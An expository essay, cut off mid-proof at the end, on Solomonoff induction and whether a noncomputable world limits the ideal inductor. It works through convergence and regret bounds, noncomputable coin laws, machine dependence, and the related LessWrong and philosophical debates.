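# Whether a noncomputable world limits what an ideal inductor can achieve

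## The ideal inductor and what a noncomputable world would be

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later. Its idealised predictor, the ideal inductor, starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason from past observations to future ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no universal method of prediction can exist. Both accept that the theory's guarantees depend on computability. The inductor considers only hypotheses that a program can express, and nobody knows whether the world can be described by a program.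 If it can't, the true hypothesis may not be among those the inductor considers.

### Prediction one bit at a time

The theory treats evidence as a growing sequence of zeros and ones. Before each bit arrives, a forecaster gives a probability for it, using only the bits so far. Classification and many other learning problems can be translated into this format. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, concedes that it leaves out the active gathering of data and covers general theories only through their forecasts.

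Laplace's rule of succession is a simple forecaster. After t bits, of which k were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) of being a one. On the sequence 1, 1, 0, it gives the bits that occur probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Such forecasts are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to each outcome that occurred, summed over time and measured in bits. Laplace's rule has losses of 1, about 0.6 and 2 bits, or roughly 3.6 in total. A forecaster that always gives one half has a total loss of exactly 3 bits. The difference, about 0.6 bits, is the regret of Laplace's rule relative to that forecaster on this sequence. Regret is often a fairer measure than loss because in some worlds no forecaster can avoid loss. For example, even a perfectly informed forecaster incurs a loss of one bit per toss of a fair coin.

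The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total log loss on a string depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the whole string (here 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12). A forecaster and a probability distribution over strings are therefore mathematically equivalent.

### Programs, and what they cannot do

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes it as a tape divided into squares, a processing unit with finitely many internal states, and a finite list of commands of the form "if you read this symbol in this state, write that symbol, move so, and enter that state". According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most logicians accept, such machines can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. One of them, the universal machine, can simulate any other when given a description of it. A Turing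 machine may reach a final state and stop, or it may run for ever.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could, always stopping with the correct answer. We could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H answers "stops", D loops forever; if H answers "never stops", D stops at once. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answered, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H can exist.

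The failure is one-sided because running a program can confirm that it stops but can never confirm that it runs forever. A guesser can therefore answer "never stops" for every program and change the answer if the program stops. Each answer changes at most once and ends up right, but while a program is still running, the guesser doesn't know whether its answer will change. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on it in this way. An oracle is a device or table that supplies answers no program can compute, such as the complete list of which programs stop.

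Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. It does this by running all programs side by side and adding the probability of each one as it halts. The running total climbs towards Omega and never exceeds it, but there is no way to tell how close the total is.

Full computability is a stronger condition. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, calls a number computable if a machine can approximate it to any requested accuracy, a sequence computable if a machine can print as many of its bits as requested, and a probability distribution computable if one machine can approximate the probability of every finite string to any requested accuracy. There are only countably many machines, so only countably many numbers, sequences and distributions are computable. There are uncountably many of each in total,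 so in this sense nearly all of them are noncomputable.

### Mixing hypotheses

A forecaster that is unsure which hypothesis to trust can take a weighted average of their predictions. For example, it might consider three hypotheses about a sequence of bits, which are that every bit is 1, that the bits alternate starting with 1, and that the bits come from a fair coin. Suppose their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the forecaster sees the bits 1, 0, 1. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

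| Bits so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

The second bit is 0, so the weight of "all ones" drops to zero. It stays there because later updates only multiply that weight, and any multiple of zero is zero. For the same reason, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight never gains any, however well it fits the data.

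The mixture gave the string 1, 0, 1 a probability of 9/32. The alternating hypothesis gave it probability 1 and had a starting weight of 1/4. The mixture gives every string at least a quarter of the probability that the alternating hypothesis gives it, because that quarter is one of the terms in the mixture's sum. This property is called dominance, and it means that the mixture's regret in log loss against the alternating hypothesis is at most 2 bits, however long the string.

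### The universal mixture

Solomonoff proposed mixing every hypothesis that a program can express. The natural candidates are the computable distributions, but no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input. Belot gives a short argument similar to the halting proof. From any such list, we can build a new program that runs the k-th listed program on input k and adds one to the result. The new program also halts on every input but differs from every program on the list, so the list is incomplete.

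Levin got round this by including programs that may stop printing without ever halting. A machine can read fair coin flips and print bits that it cannot erase. Suppose one such machine prints a 1 and then reads one flip. On heads it prints ones for ever, and on tails it computes for ever but prints nothing more. Its output begins with 1 with probability 1, with 11 with probability 1/2, and with 10 with probability 0, so the two continuations of 1 have a total probability of only 1/2. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to finite strings that allows this, so the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Machines that read flips and print in this way produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all of these, although no program can list all the computable distributions.

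The universal mixture M is the weighted sum over that list. In Rathmanner and Hutter's notation the probability of a string x is

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

where ν runs over the lower semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each additional bit of program length halves the weight. The ideal inductor is the predictor that uses M and updates it by Bayes' rule: after the string x it gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x). An equivalent definition, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses, takes M(x) to be the probability that a universal machine prints something starting with x when its input consists of fair coin flips. Short programs dominate here as well, because a program of n bits turns up by chance with probability 2 to the power −n. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

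M depends on which universal machine defines program length, and Sterkenburg makes much of the arbitrariness this brings in. The choice of machine changes how much weight a hypothesis gets. It has no effect on which hypotheses get any. Each lower semicomputable semimeasure has some positive weight, so M dominates them all, and everything outside the class has none. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that one could add all noncomputable hypotheses to the sum without altering it, since their weight would be zero. (M itself belongs to the class, though its predictions are not computable, so the inductor is an ideal in the strict sense that no computer could run it.)

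### The convergence theorem

The main argument for M is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Call the probability distribution from which the observations come the law, μ. If μ is computable, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\big(M(b\mid x_{<t})-\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] < K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

The inductor's total error is the squared gap between its probability and the true one at each step, averaged over the histories that the law might produce and summed over an infinite future. This total is finite and, apart from a constant, at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the law. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 69, ignoring the constant, so the expected squared gap can exceed 0.01 in at most 6,900 steps. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the error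 at the n-th prediction as falling faster than 1/n, which the finite total guarantees in all but a vanishing share of steps. For a deterministic computable sequence, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence.

The theorem assumes only that μ is computable. It does not require independent tosses, a stable environment or any other regularity in the usual statistical sense. The proof uses computability once, to establish that μ is a term in the mixture and that M therefore dominates it. A noncomputable law has weight zero in the mixture, so the proof does not apply. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the inductor to succeed, though it does not show that the inductor would fail.

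### Three ways for a world to be noncomputable

The phrase "a noncomputable world" covers very different situations. Distinguishing the law from the particular sequence it produces helps to separate them.

Sometimes the sequence is noncomputable but the law that generates it is computable, as in the standard example of a fair coin. The coin's law gives every string of t bits the probability 2 to the power −t, and few laws have a shorter program. Each infinite sequence has probability zero under this law, and only countably many sequences are computable, so a coin tossed forever would produce a noncomputable sequence with probability one. The convergence theorem still applies, and the inductor's probabilities approach one half, which is the best forecast anyone could make from the law and the past tosses. This kind of noncomputability is therefore harmless. The history of the universe, with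 its quantum events, is probably not the output of any program, but that alone does not refute the inductor.

In other cases the law contains a noncomputable number. Belot notes that a biased coin's law is computable exactly when its bias is, so a coin that lands heads with probability Omega has a noncomputable law. The ordinary statistical model of a coin with unknown bias allows every real number between 0 and 1, and nearly all of those are noncomputable. When the bias is noncomputable, the true law is missing from the mixture, but laws with computable biases come arbitrarily close to it. For this reason, Rathmanner and Hutter expect that the gap "should not be a major problem". When the law is computable, the inductor's probabilities eventually agree with the true ones even about events that concern the whole infinite future. This stronger agreement, called merging, requires M to give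 positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the law. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a coin with a noncomputable bias as its example of a law for which this condition fails. An inductor can therefore predict the next bit well without agreeing with the true law about the infinite future.

The most serious case is a process or device that no program can imitate. An example is a source whose n-th bit is 1 if the n-th program, in some numbering of all programs, halts and 0 if it does not. The source involves no chance, so its law puts all its probability on one sequence, and because that sequence is noncomputable, so is the law. No computable hypothesis approximates this law the way a nearby bias approximates Omega, because a program that printed the right bits forever would solve the halting problem. Yet a one-line rule fixes every bit, and a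 forecaster with an oracle for the halting problem would never be wrong, whereas no rule would have helped anyone predict the coin tosses.

### Reliable whatever the law, or as good as any forecaster

Whether these cases count against the inductor depends on what we want from it. Sterkenburg distinguishes two ideals, both called universality. Universal reliability means converging to the true probabilities whenever the law is computable, which the convergence theorem establishes for M. Universal optimality means doing nearly as well as every forecaster in a given class, whatever the sequence. Inferring success in the actual world from reliability requires a premise about nature, while inferring it from optimality requires only a premise about forecasters.

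Rathmanner and Hutter regard the premise that nature's laws are computable as a very weak assumption. They write that, by the Church–Turing thesis, the computable distributions include "essentially any conceivable natural environment", since physical systems follow precise rules and every physical system we know of is computable. The appeal to the thesis does not work. As Sterkenburg points out, Turing analysed what a person can calculate by following instructions, and a claim about what nature can do is different and much bolder. Precise rules do not guarantee computability either, since the halting sequence is defined by a precise rule but is not computable. Known physics does appear computable, which is respectable evidence for the premise but far from a guarantee.

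No forecaster is reliable without some assumption about nature. For any forecaster, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one the forecaster thought less likely (or either one, in a tie). On that sequence, the forecaster's log loss is at least one bit in every round. Such a sequence exists for the ideal inductor too, but it must be noncomputable, because the inductor's predictions converge to the truth on computable sequences.

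Commenting on *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid 1985), a paper about when observed outcomes vindicate probability forecasts, the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to anyone's knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". This is a reason not to assume that the world is computable. But Schervish also concedes that statisticians face computability restrictions, and Sterkenburg takes up this concession. Any forecasting method that people can write down and carry out is presumably a program. If so, one can drop the premise about nature and compare the inductor only with the computable forecasters, which are the programs that always halt with a probability for the next bit.

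The mathematics hardly changes, because a distribution over strings and a forecaster are the same object. The terms of M now stand for forecasters instead of hypotheses about the law, and the weights measure how far the inductor follows each one. Dominance then keeps the inductor's regret against any given computable forecaster below a fixed number of bits on every sequence, computable or not. Hans Reichenbach defended induction with similar reasoning in the 1930s. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels for a path with his stick. The man cannot know that the path leads out, but if there is a way out, he will find it by feeling along the path.

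The premise about forecasters is more plausible than the one about nature, but it can be disputed. Sterkenburg jokingly asks whether Paul the octopus was a computable prediction method. In 2010, Paul picked the winners of World Cup football matches by moving to one of two food containers. A forecaster may consult something in the world instead of calculating, and if the world contains noncomputable processes, such a forecaster need not be computable. The premise about forecasters therefore partly depends on the premise about nature that it was meant to replace.

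### Two opposed answers

On one view, a noncomputable world would not limit the inductor in any way that matters. Rathmanner and Hutter give the main reason, which is that if any computable predictor performs well in some noncomputable environment, M will also perform well there. Where no computable predictor performs well, no method that people could have programmed would have served them better. Someone who adopts the inductor as an ideal therefore need not first settle whether the laws of nature are computable.

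On the opposing view, comparing the ideal inductor with computable forecasters hides what it loses, because some regularities might be noncomputable yet learnable. The best-known example is Wei Dai's black box, which seems to solve the halting problem. A person who had tested the box on many questions with known answers might reasonably come to believe that it is an oracle and rely on it. The ideal inductor gives that hypothesis zero weight at the start and after any amount of evidence.

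## The bound against every computable forecaster

The argument that a noncomputable world is harmless rests on dominance. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the alternating one had a starting weight of a quarter, so the mixture could never fall more than 2 bits behind it. The same reasoning applies to M and every computable forecaster, and it doesn't depend on where the bits come from.

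### Deriving the bound

Take any computable forecaster, and let p(x) be the probability it gives to a finite string x. Since p is a computable distribution, it is one of the terms in the sum that defines M, with some positive weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as this one term:

$$M(x)\ \ge\ w\,p(x)$$

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

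$$-\log_2 M(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 p(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the inductor's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is the forecaster's, so the inductor's regret is at most log₂(1/w) bits. (The inductor's true loss can be slightly smaller than the left side, because a semimeasure may give the empty string a probability below one.) Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, put the weight at about 2 to the power −K(p), where K(p) is the length of the forecaster's shortest program, so the regret is at most about K(p) bits.

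The inequality holds for any finite string x, whether its bits come from a coin, an oracle, or an adversary who knows the inductor's forecasts in advance. The convergence theorem averages over the histories that a computable law might produce, but this derivation doesn't assume a law or take an average.

Suppose the world's physics is noncomputable, and a forecaster with a 100-bit program has a total loss of 400,000 bits over a million observations. The inductor's loss is then at most about 400,100 bits. The extra 100 bits average 0.0001 bits per observation, and this average shrinks as the data grow.

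The bound holds against all computable forecasters at once, so the inductor's loss is at most the smallest sum of a forecaster's loss and its program length. Suppose one forecaster has a 100-bit program and loses 0.4 bits per observation, while another has a 10,000-bit program and loses 0.3. After 10,000 observations, the simpler forecaster gives the tighter bound, 4,100 bits against 13,000. After a million, the more complex one gives the tighter bound, 310,000 bits against 400,100. The inductor's loss stays within the tighter bound in both cases, without anyone having to choose the forecaster's complexity in advance.

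The hardest test is the sequence in which every bit is one the inductor gave a probability of one half or less, so that it loses at least one bit in every round. A forecaster that always assigns one half loses exactly one bit per round. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* (2011), a post by cousin_it on the rationality forum LessWrong, could not see how the gap between their total losses could stay finite. It stays finite because the inductor's probabilities approach one half quickly enough. If the always-one-half forecaster has a 10-bit program, the inductor's total excess loss never exceeds about 10 bits. Each time the inductor gives the bit that occurs a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the other forecaster, so this can happen at most 31 times, even in an infinite sequence.

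### How programs that print bits become forecasters

The bound can look suspicious to someone who thinks of M as a collection of programs that each print one fixed sequence. If the data are noncomputable, every such program eventually makes a mistake, and its weight then drops to zero for good. It is unclear what could still be making good forecasts after that.

The survivors are programs that read coin flips as they run. Any computable forecaster can be turned into such a program, which treats the flips as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. If the forecaster gives the first bit a probability of 3/4 of being 1, the program prints 1 when the number is below 3/4 and 0 when it is above. It then splits the interval containing the number in the proportions of the next forecast, and so on for each bit. The program prints a string x with probability exactly p(x), and it is longer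 than the forecaster's program only by a fixed amount for the splitting procedure. The data never rule out this program as long as the forecaster never gives probability zero to a bit that then occurs.

In an earlier post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* (2011), cousin_it called the proof of the bound tricky and explained in the comments that the hard part was showing that the two descriptions of M are equivalent, after which the conclusion is trivial. According to the post, a computable human cannot beat the inductor's accumulated log score by more than a constant, "even if the universe is uncomputable and loves the human".

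### The map and the territory

The philosophical use of the bound goes back at least to an online exchange in 2009. Abram Demski had objected that Solomonoff's mixture assumes a computable universe. He argued that a truly universal distribution should give some probability to a noncomputable universe, since one is conceivable. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, took the same position. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the mixture "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable" but is meant to do as well as any computable distribution that someone could put over the universe. People can reason about noncomputable things, but if that reasoning is itself computable, the mixture already contains a forecaster that reasons the same way. Two weeks later Yudkowsky supported this with the log-loss argument derived above.

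Dai accepted the point for an unaided human. Such a person might come to believe in noncomputable physics, but the belief would give them no advantage over the inductor in a prediction game. Dai then asked about people who extend themselves with noncomputable devices. The bound would not cover them.

In the LessWrong post *Solomonoff Induction Still Works If the Universe Is Uncomputable*, Christopher King (2023) argued that the Church–Turing thesis about human calculation is enough to justify the inductor, without the stronger claim that nature is computable. This distinction is sound, and it answers the simplest form of Demski's objection, because giving noncomputable laws zero weight does not by itself make the inductor forecast worse than people do.

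Another LessWrong proposal tried to replace Solomonoff's theory and arrived at the same result. It was motivated by the worry that an inductor could never accept a black box for the halting problem, even when believing in one would be useful. It proposed putting weights on computable strategies instead of on models of the world, and cutting a strategy's weight by a constant factor whenever it predicts badly. For bit prediction, this is Solomonoff's theory with some noise added to each model. Suppose every mistake divides a strategy's weight by nine. Bayes' rule has the same effect if we read each guess as a forecast with 90% confidence, because a correct guess then multiplies the weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1. A commenter on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* described trying to improve on Solomonoff induction by weighting predictors, then realising that the two methods were the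 same.

Computer scientists study such guarantees as "prediction with expert advice". Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked whether the universal predictor's guarantees could still hold if the universe produced an arbitrary sequence. If they did, a preference for simple hypotheses would be justified even in a world with some noncomputable structure. Marcus Hutter answered that the theory of expert advice makes no assumptions about the sequence and instead restricts the class of predictors, for example to the computable ones. An ordinary Bayesian mixture is enough under log loss, but other ways of scoring predictions require different methods.

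Dai also pointed out that a computable person may state a probability in notation that no program can evaluate. For the source whose bits record which programs halt, a person could write in round n, "the probability of a 1 is one if the n-th program halts and zero otherwise". A simple program can write this sentence for every n, and the forecast is always right. The bound does not cover such a forecaster, because a computable forecaster must halt with a usable number. The exclusion is reasonable when the forecaster has to supply a number before the next bit arrives, since a person can write the sentence without knowing the number.

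The mixture could instead include every distribution that some fixed notation can express. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win* observed that it would satisfy the same bound, with the same proof. The algebra works for any countable collection of forecasters, so computability matters only in deciding which rivals to include. The "map" argument is therefore as strong as the premise that our own forecasts are computable.

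### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Sterkenburg compares this argument with Reichenbach's, in which the blind man follows the path because it will lead him out if anything will. Reichenbach applied the idea to the straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If 60 of the first 100 observations are ones, the estimate is 60%. The estimates converge to the long-run frequency if it exists, and otherwise no rule could find it. Reichenbach could not rule out sequences whose frequencies have no limit, just as nobody can rule out noncomputable sequences in advance.

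The modern version is much stronger. The straight rule is guaranteed only to approach the correct frequency eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, it would settle on one half and never use the alternation. The ideal inductor is compared with forecasters that exploit any computable pattern, and its regret relative to them has a numerical bound at every finite length.

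Reichenbach's defence also has the well-known weakness that it does not single out the straight rule. A rule that adds 1/n to the observed frequency after n observations converges to the same limits. Demski raised a similar difficulty in reply to Yudkowsky, noting that other noncomputable distributions dominate M, so doing as well as every computable distribution is no reason to prefer M to them. Sterkenburg points to a simpler alternative, a mixture of only the computable distributions, which has the same kind of bound without needing semimeasures. The argument supports a family of predictors whose forecasts can differ.

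M also differs from the blind man's stick in that nobody can use it, because its forecasts are not computable. One could approximate them, but the approximation has to stop at some point to give a forecast. Sterkenburg explains that if a program decides when to stop, the result is just another computable forecaster, without M's guarantee. The bound therefore justifies M only as a standard for judging forecasts, which is less than Reichenbach wanted for induction.

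### A bounded total does not mean convergence

Log loss adds up over time, so a good forecast in one round can offset a bad one in another. Suppose a rival forecaster always assigns probability 1/2, while the inductor alternates between assigning 2/3 and 3/8 to the bit that occurs. Since 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4, both have a total log loss of exactly 2 bits over each pair of rounds. The inductor's regret against this rival never exceeds zero, even though its forecasts never converge to 1/2.

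When a computable law generates the data, this offsetting cannot continue indefinitely. Any departure from the true probabilities increases the expected loss, so the departures must shrink toward zero if the total excess is finite. An arbitrary sequence has no true probabilities to average over, so this step of the argument is unavailable.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that convergence can fail on a Martin-Löf random sequence, one that passes every effective statistical test of whether it could have come from a given law. On such a sequence, M's probability for the observed string never exceeds a fixed multiple of the law's. Dominance also keeps it above a fixed fraction of the law's, so the total losses of M and the law always stay within a constant of each other. Even so, for a fair coin, they constructed a universal mixture and a Martin-Löf random sequence on which the mixture's forecasts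 do not converge to one half. They left open whether this happens for every universal mixture.

Under the fair coin's law, the sequences on which convergence fails have a combined probability of zero, so anyone who believes that the data come from a coin can ignore them. This reasoning doesn't apply in a noncomputable world, because the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik used has a mathematical definition (roughly, the first random sequence in dictionary order), so a deterministic source could produce it every time.

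Sterkenburg notes that the log-loss bound does not guarantee that the inductor converges to the correct bits whenever some computable forecaster does. It does guarantee this when the rival's total loss is finite, because the inductor's total is then finite too, and its probabilities for the bits that occur must approach one. But a rival can converge so slowly that its total loss grows without limit. The inductor could then match that total while still making an occasional bad forecast. For the same reason, a good overall score does not guarantee good forecasts on a chosen part of the sequence.

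### When every computable forecaster does badly

Regret measures loss relative to other forecasters, so a forecaster with small regret may still have a large loss if the others are poor. Schubert's *Predictability and Randomness* describes the extreme case by counting the bits a predictor saves compared with always predicting a probability of one half. A sequence is random exactly when this saving stays sufficiently low for every effective predictor.

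The digits of Chaitin's Omega form such a sequence. If a source prints them one after another, no computable forecaster can do appreciably better than assigning each digit a probability of one half. The bound then limits the inductor's loss to about one bit per observation plus a constant, the same limit as for tosses of a fair coin. But a forecaster with an oracle for the halting problem could predict every digit of Omega, while even a forecaster that knew the coin was fair could do no better on the tosses. We therefore cannot use the bound to tell whether the inductor has missed a regularity or there was none to find.

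Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with this. He claims that an unaided, computable person would predict the Omega source no better than the inductor does. That is a reason not to prefer human judgement to the inductor's, but it does not show that the inductor has lost nothing.

### The size of the constant

The bound is useful only when log₂(1/w) is small compared with the amount of data. LessWrong's reference page on Solomonoff induction says that the mixture contains "an exact copy of you", and that the inductor's error relative to that copy is therefore bounded. It adds that the copy starts with a very low weight because it is so complex. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program imitating a person has a trillion bits and the person forecasts a billion observations. The bound then permits a regret of 1,000 bits per observation. The fair-coin forecaster, whose program is very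 short, already gives a far better guarantee. The inductor might match the person's forecasts through a much shorter program that captures only the relevant skill, but the existence of the copy does not show that such a program exists.

The constant also depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that defines program length. Moving from one ordinary programming language to another adds at most the length of an interpreter, but less ordinary machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing computable weights for the mixture, which makes it easy to build a bad example. Suppose the mixture gives weight 9/10 to the hypothesis that the sequence is all zeros, 9/100 to a single one followed by zeros, 9/1000 to two ones followed by zeros, and so on for a million hypotheses. The remaining weight, 10 to the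 power −1,000,000, goes to M itself.

This new mixture still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it counts as universal. If the source prints only ones, the new inductor assigns a 90% probability to a zero at each of the first million observations. It loses about 3.3 million bits over those observations, while a forecaster that always predicts a one with certainty loses nothing. The bound still holds because its constant for this machine is a little over 3.3 million bits.

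Nobody would choose these weights on purpose, but the bound does not exclude them, so any preference for a sensible machine needs a separate justification. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists the dependence on the machine as one of two well-known problems with the theory. The usual response, as Neth reports it, is that different versions of the mixture converge as more data come in. This is little help to someone whose data run out first. It also assumes that the data come from a computable law, which the regret bound was supposed to make unnecessary. The response fails on arbitrary sequences, since Sterkenburg has proved that for any two of these universal predictors there is a sequence on which their forecasts never come to agree. Even on such a sequence, dominance keeps their total losses within a constant of each other, but that constant again depends on the two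 machines.

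## How much loss a noncomputable source causes

The regret bound limits how much worse the inductor can do than computable forecasters, but it doesn't limit how much worse all of them can do than someone who knows a noncomputable law. This extra loss is about ten bits in total over a million observations for some noncomputable sources, and more than half a bit on every observation, indefinitely, for others. It depends on how closely a computable law can approximate the source and how long a program that approximation needs.

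### Imitating a noncomputable law

Let μ be the law that generates the bits, computable or not. Someone who knows μ uses its probabilities as forecasts and has a total log loss of −log₂ μ(x) on a string x. The inductor's excess loss over this informed forecaster is log₂(μ(x)/M(x)). Its average over the strings of length n that the law might produce is the relative entropy of μ and M:

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,M)=\sum_{x\ \text{of length}\ n}\mu(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}$$

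Now take any computable law ν. Dominance keeps the inductor's loss on every string within K(ν) bits of ν's loss, up to a constant c. If we subtract the informed forecaster's loss from both sides and average over the strings, we get

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,M)\ \le\ K(\nu)+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)+c$$

The first term on the right is the length of the program for the imitation. The second is the expected loss from using the imitation in place of the true law. As with the regret bound, we can choose a different ν for each n.

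If μ is computable, it can serve as its own imitation, so the second term is zero and the excess is at most K(μ) bits plus the constant. The convergence theorem follows because the inductor's total squared error is at most 0.69 times its expected excess loss in bits. This inequality also holds for noncomputable laws, so any bound on the excess loss limits how often the forecasts can be far from the true probabilities.

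No guarantee covers all noncomputable laws, and in that sense Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) are right to say in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff induction "makes no guarantees if μ is not computable". However, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derived a conditional guarantee from the inequality above. If the expected excess loss of even one computable forecaster grows more slowly than n, the inductor's excess loss per observation also shrinks to zero.

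### A coin with a noncomputable bias

Consider a coin that lands heads with probability θ, a noncomputable number close to one half. A law that keeps only the first m binary digits of θ is computable, since a program can contain any finite list of digits. Its bias is wrong by at most 2 to the power −m. Near one half, an error of δ in the bias adds about 2.9δ² bits of loss per flip, so each further digit cuts this loss to roughly a quarter. Over a million flips, the two parts of the bound compare as follows.

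| Binary digits kept | Bits to state the digits | Cost of the remaining error, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | about 2,800 | about 2,800 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | about 13 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.003 | about 15 |
| 20 | 20 | under 0.00001 | about 20 |

For a million flips, five binary digits of the bias are too few and twenty are more than the inductor needs. Keeping about half of log₂ n digits makes the squared error at most 1/n, which adds no more than about 3 bits of loss over all n flips. The inductor's expected excess loss is then about half of log₂ n, or 10 bits for a million flips, plus a few bits to state the number of digits and a fixed amount for the program that turns a bias into forecasts.

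Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same rate more neatly by using Laplace's rule of succession as the imitation. One short program computes the rule for every bias and every n. The rule gives the same probability to each possible number of heads from 0 to n, and divides that probability equally among the possible orders of the flips. It therefore loses log₂(n + 1) bits on the number of heads, or 19.9 bits for a million flips. Someone who knew that the bias was near one half would lose about 11.0 bits on average, since the number of heads is usually close to half a million. Both lose the same amount on the order of the flips, given the number of heads, so the rule's expected excess loss is about 8.9 bits after a million flips and about 18.9 after a trillion.

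If Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program, the inductor's expected excess loss over a million flips is at most about 109 bits, ignoring the constant, and its total squared error is at most about 76. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 on at most 7,600 flips. In the earlier example, which had a computable law and a program of the same length, the limit was 6,900 flips.

If the bias is computable, the inductor does better than Laplace's rule in the long run. On a fair coin, the rule's excess keeps growing with the logarithm of n, whereas the inductor's stays below a fixed number of bits. If the bias is noncomputable, the limit on the inductor's excess rises slowly with n instead. Hutter generalizes this to laws with d parameters, where the excess grows like d/2 times log₂ n under mild conditions. For instance, a source in which the probability of each bit depends on the three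 bits before it has eight parameters. If all eight are noncomputable, the inductor's excess over a million observations is about 80 bits, plus a constant.

### A coin that needs a new digit for every flip

A coin's probability of heads could be Omega, whose digits no program can compress. The inductor would still lose only about ten bits in a million flips, because the later digits of the probability hardly affect its forecasts. The twentieth binary digit changes the probability by about one millionth.

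A different coin uses a new digit of Omega for each flip. Its probability of heads on flip n is 0.9 if the n-th digit is 1, and 0.1 if it is 0. Someone who knows the digits loses 0.469 bits per flip on average, which is the unavoidable loss for a coin with a bias of 0.9. Someone who does not know them cannot tell which bias applies, since the earlier flips depend only on earlier digits. Neither M nor any computable forecaster can do appreciably better than assigning a probability of one half, which loses one bit per flip. The inductor therefore loses about 0.53 bits per flip more than the informed forecaster, or about 531,000 bits over a million flips, and the excess per flip never shrinks.

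A single noncomputable number completely determines the law of each coin, and it can be the same number for both. The coins differ in how quickly they use its digits. Intermediate cases are easy to construct. Suppose that each digit of Omega sets the bias for a thousand flips in a row. A computable forecaster can start each block by giving equal weight to biases of 0.9 and 0.1, then update on the flips, losing at most one extra bit per block. The total excess still grows in proportion to n, but at no more than 0.001 bits per flip, which would matter in few applications. If the first digit instead sets the bias for one flip, the second for two, the third for four and so on, a million flips use only twenty digits, and the same forecaster loses at most about 20 bits more than someone who knows all the digits.

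### Only computable sequences have a bounded total

When a source involves no chance, an informed forecaster loses nothing, so all of the inductor's loss is excess. On a computable sequence, its total loss is at most the length of a program that prints the sequence, plus a constant. Conversely, if the inductor's total loss on a sequence never exceeds some fixed number of bits, the sequence is computable.

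A related fact in Gács (2021), *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, has an easier proof that conveys the idea. Suppose that, for some fixed number c and every n, a program of at most c bits correctly computes each of the first n bits of a sequence from its position. There are only finitely many programs that short, so one of them must work for arbitrarily large n. That program computes every bit correctly, so the sequence is computable.

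The argument for M needs more care because many programs contribute to its forecasts. Suppose that the total loss never exceeds c bits. M then gives every opening segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−c), after a small adjustment to c because M may give the empty string a probability less than one. Call a string heavy if M gives it more than half that probability. A program can approximate M from below, so it can list all heavy strings, although it cannot generally tell when the list for a given length is complete. The probabilities of all strings of the same length sum to at most one, so fewer than 2^(c+1) strings of any one length are heavy.

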